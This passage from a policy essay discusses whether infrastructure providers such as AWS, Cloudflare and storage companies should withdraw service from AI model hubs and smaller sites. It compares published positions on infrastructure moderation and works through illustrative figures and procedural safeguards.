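| LLaMA, 2023 | GitHub removed the download script; Cloudflare's response is unknown | Copyright | Meta | Not public | Script restored; weights available by torrent throughout |
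| Civitai, 2023 | OctoML filtered images, then stopped making them | Safe and responsible use of AI | Journalists | Days | Other companies took over; downloads unaffected |
| Models of real people, 2025 | Amazon took no known action over Hugging Face's files | None | Journalists, aiming at the hub | None known | The hub removed some |
| Nudify sites, 2025–26 | Cloudflare kept serving at least 104 | None for these sites | Researchers and campaigners | None known | Most still online |
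| Kimi K3, 2026 | Microsoft offered it through a partner; three clouds discussed a deal | None | US officials, aiming at the developer | None | Weights and paid access still available |

Every withdrawal in the table followed publicity or political pressure except GitHub's, which followed a legal notice. In the four cases about models, the weights never became hard for a determined person to get.

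### The case for restraint

In December 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and a coalition of 56 rights organisations launched Protect the Stack, a statement addressed to infrastructure companies. The "stack" is the set of services a website runs on, from its storage down to the cables. The signatories, who include the American Civil Liberties Union and the Tor Project, want these companies to leave content alone, with rare exceptions.

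Much of their case is that Twitter can block a single tweet, while AWS can only refuse service to a whole site or account. But AWS's current terms let it remove particular content, and Cloudflare can do the same with its R2 storage. The argument is nearly right about Hugging Face, though, because Amazon can't safely delete one of the hub's models without Hugging Face's help.

The signatories also object that users are bound by the terms of every company between them and their audience. Someone who uploads a model to a hub has never agreed to the storage company's rules and may not know which company it is. A hub that removes a model can leave a note explaining why, but if the storage company closes the hub's account, the uploader's page stops working.

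Providers' mistakes tend to hurt people with few alternatives. In 2018 Cloudflare refused to serve Switter, a social network where sex workers could find and vet clients, because of the new American law against online sex trafficking. EFF points out that Cloudflare and the technology press wrote far less about this than about Kiwi Farms. A small hub for lawful adult image models is in a similar position. Its fees would hardly cover an hour of a lawyer's time, so a nervous provider has good reason to drop it, whereas the provider would at least contact Hugging Face first.

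Removing material can also defeat its own purpose. The statement gives the example of efforts against extremism that erased journalists' records of atrocities. Similarly, removing a model like GPT-4chan could keep researchers from using it to study or detect hate speech.

The *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability* (2015), written by civil-society groups from around the world, state that the law should not require a company to restrict content until a court has found it unlawful, and that no company should have to judge legality for itself. They also call for any restriction to cover only the content at issue and use the least restrictive technical means. The principles don't forbid a company from enforcing its own policy, but they set conditions on how it does so.

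They also tell governments not to seek "voluntary" removals through informal pressure. Senator Lieberman's call for companies to drop WikiLeaks was pressure of this kind, and so would be a threat of sanctions meant to make American clouds drop K3. AWS's contract makes such pressure easier to apply because it lets AWS close an account at a government's mere request.

EFF has had trouble deciding which companies this covers. It once argued that intermediaries "need to stay away from this fight entirely", and in its first post on Kiwi Farms it counted CDNs among the essential services. EFF (2022) published a correction in the same month as the joint statement. It now classed undersea cables and basic protocols as essential infrastructure, and said payment processors, certificate authorities and app stores come close. It described CDNs and security services as "not really infra", because a customer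 who loses one can usually find another. On this view, a company like Cloudflare should stop comparing itself to a public utility.

That correction removes much of Cloudflare's defense, but it doesn't settle how to classify storage. EFF's test is whether the customer has a realistic alternative, which may depend on the customer's resources. More money makes moving easier for most websites, but the richest model hubs also have the most data to move, so storage is closer to essential for Hugging Face than for a hobbyist. EFF also accepts that a CDN matters more to a company that has to send a very large file to many people, which is most of what a model hub does.

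The test also assumes that another provider is willing to take the customer. Kiwi Farms found VanwaTech, a host that describes itself as neutral and uncensored, according to Vu and colleagues. A hub that needed thousands of disks and a fast network would have far fewer companies to ask, and all of them could be under the same pressure.

### The case for stepping in

Ruddock and Glaser argue that serving a site is not neutral but a decision, just as dropping it is. They cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argues that online abuse itself silences people, particularly women, minorities and political dissenters. They think waiting for the courts doesn't solve this, because police and judges have a poor record of helping these victims.

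This argument is strong when a model is used to make sexual images of real people. A woman whose face a LoRA was trained to reproduce may be a customer of neither Amazon nor Hugging Face, but she is the one harmed if both leave the file up. The argument is much weaker for the leaked LLaMA weights or a general model without refusals, because nobody can identify who would be harmed if the providers did nothing.

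Victims also turn to providers when they have nowhere else to go. Kiwi Farms had no moderation staff, as Looney noted for GNET, so Clara Sorrenti could not appeal to the site and put pressure on its suppliers instead. Victims of a nudify service with a false address in Belize are in the same position. The argument applies less to a model hub with a working complaints desk.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, expects pressure on infrastructure providers to moderate to grow, whether or not people like it. In Techdirt's *The Inexorable Push For Infrastructure Moderation* (2021), he contrasts two views of online speech. People who take a "rights" view distrust anyone who tries to sort good speech from bad, while those who take a "public health" view weigh speech against the harm it does to others. As more people take the public health view, they expect platforms to moderate, and a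 platform that refuses becomes a problem for its suppliers.

Zittrain also contrasts online services with guns and video recorders, whose makers used to argue that any misuse happened after the product had left the factory. An online service has no such moment, he writes, because the company supplies it anew each time and can keep changing it. Open weights do have one, when someone downloads them. OctoML supplied Civitai's models anew with every prompt, so it could not use the manufacturers' argument. A storage company can refuse future downloads, but it has no influence over the copies that people already have.

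In *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation*, Goodman (2024) treats the objections to withdrawal as reasons to regulate it rather than forbid it. He thinks a provider should normally judge whether a site moderates at all and leave individual posts to the site. Before terminating service, it should notify whoever is closest to the content, then try a milder measure. It should act only on harms it can recognise without much context, and be more careful if it dominates its market, since losing one of two app stores hurts more than losing one of hundreds of registrars.

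His condition about context works well for models. Under it, a provider could act against a service with "undress" in its name, but would hesitate over a file called "Test model" unless someone supplied the missing description.

Goodman also describes a list of grounds that some companies already use. In May 2020 a group of leading registrars and registries agreed to act against technical abuse, such as malware and phishing, but not to act on website content. They made exceptions for threats to human life, such as child sexual abuse material, human trafficking, illegal opioid sales, and specific and credible incitement to violence. Models that make abuse images or write malware fit this list as awkwardly as they fit the cloud companies' terms, so storage companies that wanted a similar agreement would have to mention models explicitly.

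### Distance from the user

In Stratechery's *A Framework for Moderation*, written after Cloudflare dropped 8chan, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that a company's responsibility for moderation depends on the kind of service it provides. He gives platforms such as Facebook wide discretion, because they amplify what people post and their users can publish elsewhere. He thinks internet access providers should consider only whether something is legal. Infrastructure companies, which fall in between, should generally do the same, but act as a backstop when a platform refuses to moderate. He supported the removal of 8chan on that ground.

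Thompson later put the question to senior executives at Microsoft, Google Cloud, Stripe and Cloudflare for Stratechery's *Moderation in Infrastructure*. Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud described a case much like a model hub's, in which one of an application's many users breaks the rules. He said it would be wrong to shut down the whole application, so Google tells its customer to deal with the user. Microsoft's Brad Smith said a cloud company should ask whether the service as a whole makes reasonable efforts, and that Microsoft would not be comfortable hosting one that refused to moderate.

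Smith also gave three signs that a service belongs in the upper layer: it controls individual items, it faces the public, and its content can go viral. A model hub shows the first two and sometimes the third. The Amazon storage that Hugging Face uses shows none of them, but Bedrock, where AWS chooses the models and returns their answers, shows the first two. AWS therefore has different responsibilities for the same weights depending on which product they are in.

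Sharing revenue with a model's developer would tie a cloud provider even more closely to the model, and the provider could hardly claim that it merely carries it. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) notes that a K3 deal could be the first big revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI firm and a major American cloud company.

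The difficulty with Thompson's backstop is deciding when a platform has refused to act. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, kept Parler as a customer because he thought nobody could immediately know how much it was to blame for the Capitol riot. He also worried about companies suddenly "flocking" to the same decision. Thompson faulted AWS for not dealing with Parler earlier, but AWS told the court that it had been warning Parler since November 2020, apparently without setting a deadline.

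### What changes when the content is a weight file

Cloudflare's fire-brigade argument supports keeping DDoS protection on a site, but it doesn't cover storage. A provider could therefore refuse to store a model and still protect the site that offers it.

The timing of a cutoff matters much more for model weights than for a forum, which loses something every day it is offline. Suppose people download a new model 1,000 times on its first day and downloads halve each day after that, so the total approaches 2,000.

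| The provider removes the file after | Downloads it prevents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 days | 500 | 25% |
| 7 days | About 16 | Under 1% |

Even these figures overstate what the provider achieves, because they assume that nobody who has the file uploads it again. Shawn Presser needed only 75 minutes to replace Meta's link to LLaMA. But late removal prevents more downloads of the models that stay popular for years. It can also help a private person whose likeness is in an obscure LoRA, if the next person to look for it would have been someone she knows. Thompson similarly argued about 8chan that inconvenience keeps out people who are not yet committed.

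Acting quickly conflicts with hearing the other side first, and a temporary hold on the file is probably the best answer. If the complaint is wrong, the provider can restore access, and the uploader has lost a few days. The *Manila Principles* allow restriction before a hearing in exceptional circumstances, if a review follows as soon as practicable. They also call for penalties for complaints made in bad faith, which would matter here because a developer could use a hold to delay a competitor's launch.

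None of this supports closing a hub quickly. Most of its files have been public for months, so closing it today instead of next month would protect hardly anyone but would immediately harm other users.

A provider has more reason to defer to a hub that acts on complaints. Gorwa and Veale think hubs could become a fair and proportionate point of control if they put more resources into moderation. Hugging Face's record is mixed, since it removed some models of real people, but after repeated press coverage. A provider could check a hub's record by sending it 50 well-documented complaints and counting how many get a decision within a week.

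### Two invented sites

This example uses invented numbers to compare four responses. One company stores the models of two sites as whole files and shields both sites from attacks. The larger site, a hub, has a million models, and 5,000 of them break the company's published rules. The smaller site has 1,000 models, and 900 of them break the rules. The hub acts on nine out of ten complaints, while the smaller site ignores them all.

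| Response | Large hub | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Send the site a list of the prohibited models | 4,500 go, 500 remain | All 900 remain |
| Delete the remaining listed files | The last 500 go | 900 go, until the operator uploads them again |
| Refuse storage but keep the shield | 995,000 permitted models go offline as well | 100 permitted models go offline as well |
| End all service | The same, and the hub is open to attack | The same, and the site is open to attack |

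**Notice.** After the provider writes to the large hub, the hub removes nine in ten of its prohibited models, which makes termination harder to justify. Closing the hub at the start would have taken down 199 permitted models for each prohibited one. Closing it after the removals would take down 1,990. Closing the small site would take down one permitted model for every nine prohibited ones, and notice doesn't change that ratio.

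**Single files.** Deleting listed files works at both sites as long as the list is accurate. If the company tries to find the prohibited models itself, deletion goes badly wrong at the large hub. Suppose an automatic test is right 99% of the time, which is generous for weight files. If the company ran it on the whole of the large hub at the start, it would correctly flag 4,950 models and wrongly flag 9,950, so about two-thirds of the deletions would be mistakes. At the small site, it would correctly flag 891 and wrongly flag one. The results differ because permitted models are so common at the large hub that even a 1% error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

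With Hugging Face's real storage system, the company would need the hub's help to delete the last 500.

**One service.** Refusing to store the large hub's files is almost as destructive as closing it. For the small site, refusal is reasonable once the operator has ignored the notice and restored deleted files. But if its models are LoRAs of 100 MB each, the whole collection is 100 GB, and the operator can copy it to another company in a little over two hours at 100 megabits a second. Losing free delivery might hurt the operator for longer, since a million downloads would cost $9,000 at the nine cents a gigabyte that AWS charged in 2023.

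**Full termination.** Ending the protection as well only exposes the site to attack. That might keep the small site offline for longer, but only because attackers took it down. The provider would do better to keep the protection and report any illegal models to the police, unless the operator is using the provider's network to deliver the same files from another host. In that case delivery and protection are hard to separate, and a provider that can't block the files individually has a good reason to end both.

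A provider can therefore most easily justify dropping a site that can find another provider the same day. Dropping the site would achieve more if other companies refused it too, which is how Kiwi Farms went offline, but Collison and the signatories of *Protect the Stack* fear coordinated refusal most.

The published positions agree on the large hub but differ on the small site. The table assumes that the small site has ignored every complaint.

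| Position | Large hub | Small site, if the 900 models are illegal | Small site, if they are lawful but harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the Stack | Keep it | Might act, as a rare exception | Keep it |
| Act only on court orders | Remove the models a court names | Wait for the order | Keep it |
| Thompson in Stratechery | Leave it to the hub | Remove them | Keep it by default, but act as a backstop against serious harm |
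| Goodman | Notify the hub | Act, starting with the mildest step | Act only if the harm is plain without context |
| Anti-Defamation League's "primary purpose" test | Remove the prohibited models | Drop the site from every product | Drop it, if the test extends beyond extremism |

Nobody in this table would close the large hub, so a provider that did so because of half a percent of its models would have little support from either camp. The camps disagree mainly about lawful but harmful models, and which side has the better case depends on what the models are. The case for intervention is stronger if the small site advertises LoRAs for making sexual images of named women, because the people harmed are identifiable, the purpose is plain and the operator won't respond. If the site instead offers general language models without refusals, the provider would be guessing about future misuse by strangers,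 so restraint is easier to defend even though the operator ignores complaints.

### Fair procedure

A provider willing to act needs to tell its customers in advance what it will act on. Kurian told Thompson that Google revises its acceptable-use policy every six to twelve months. If something new is lawful but debatable, Google leaves it up by default and considers whether to change the policy. This process is slow to address a new kind of model, but a hub can plan around it, which it can't do with a clause that bans anything "harmful" in the provider's sole judgment.

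A provider's grounds for dropping a customer should also describe what the customer does and apply to every customer. Zittrain gives the example of a website that asked for tips about people who helped with abortions in Texas. GoDaddy dropped it for collecting information about people without their consent. He asks whether a host should treat volunteers who identify Capitol rioters the same way if they start asking for tips. A ban on AI models that depict real people raises the same problem, since it covers satire of Vladimir Putin as well as sexual images of an actress. A provider that wants to allow the satire has to prohibit sexual use specifically.

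A complaint needs enough detail for someone to check it. The *Manila Principles* ask the sender to identify the item, explain which rule it breaks, give contact details and declare good faith. For a weight file, the sender should add the file's hash, its base model and any evidence of its purpose, such as the page that advertises it. A provider should not insist on sample outputs, because making them can be a crime. The complaint form also needs a place to report the problem. Cloudflare's form had no place for terrorist content when the Anti-Defamation League tried to report it.

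The customer then needs time to answer and, if it loses, time to leave. Smith said a cloud company should not call a customer at noon and give it two hours. How much time is fair depends on the size of the collection. The small site in the example needs an afternoon, while the 60 days AWS allows could be too short for Hugging Face.

Megan Squire's advice to limit advance notice was based on extremist sites. It makes less sense for models, because the operator of a small site probably has every LoRA on a disk at home and loses little when cut off without warning.

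The *Manila Principles* would let the customer have a decision reviewed and would restore the content if the customer wins. A storage company should therefore block access to a disputed file but keep the data until the review is over, unless keeping it is illegal. Reviews do reverse some decisions. Goodman cites Meta's figure of about 198,000 successful appeals against hate-speech decisions in the last three months of 2022, but without the total number of appeals, this figure doesn't show how often Meta was wrong.

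An internal review still leaves the company judging itself. The internet policy expert Konstantinos Komaitis proposes an independent "Infrastructure Appeals Panel" in Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?*. Providers would pay for it and write its rules with users. Goodman doubts that companies would fund a body that took away their discretion. Cloudflare was also sceptical of private justice, and wrote in 2019 that Facebook's planned oversight board would apply terms that Facebook could change at will. A panel could meet part of that objection if its rulings bound the companies and no company could rewrite the rules alone. It would be too slow to decide whether to hold a new model on the day of its release, but it could review the hold afterwards and hear a hub's case before its provider closes the account.

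Goodman notes that the detailed rules on internal complaints and out-of-court settlement in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms, not to the infrastructure beneath them. A person whose model Hugging Face removes can use those procedures. If Amazon closed Hugging Face's account, the hub would be entitled to a statement of reasons but would have to negotiate or sue to get the account back.

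Outsiders can't judge any of these procedures without figures. Cloudflare's reports, for example, leave out most complaints about its pass-through services. A useful report would separate complaints about storage, about delivery and protection, and about running models. For each category, it would show how many complaints came from governments, counting informal requests, as well as what the provider did, how long it took and how many decisions it reversed. Outsiders could also use these figures to test Cloudflare's claim that authoritarian governments sent more requests after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan. Yen wants similar openness from the backbone carriers.

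These reports shouldn't name every site, since publicity about nudify apps has led people to look for them. Totals by category would be enough for the public, and providers could give the names to researchers in confidence. The DSA gives vetted researchers access to data from very large platforms, but Goodman points out that this right doesn't extend to infrastructure companies.
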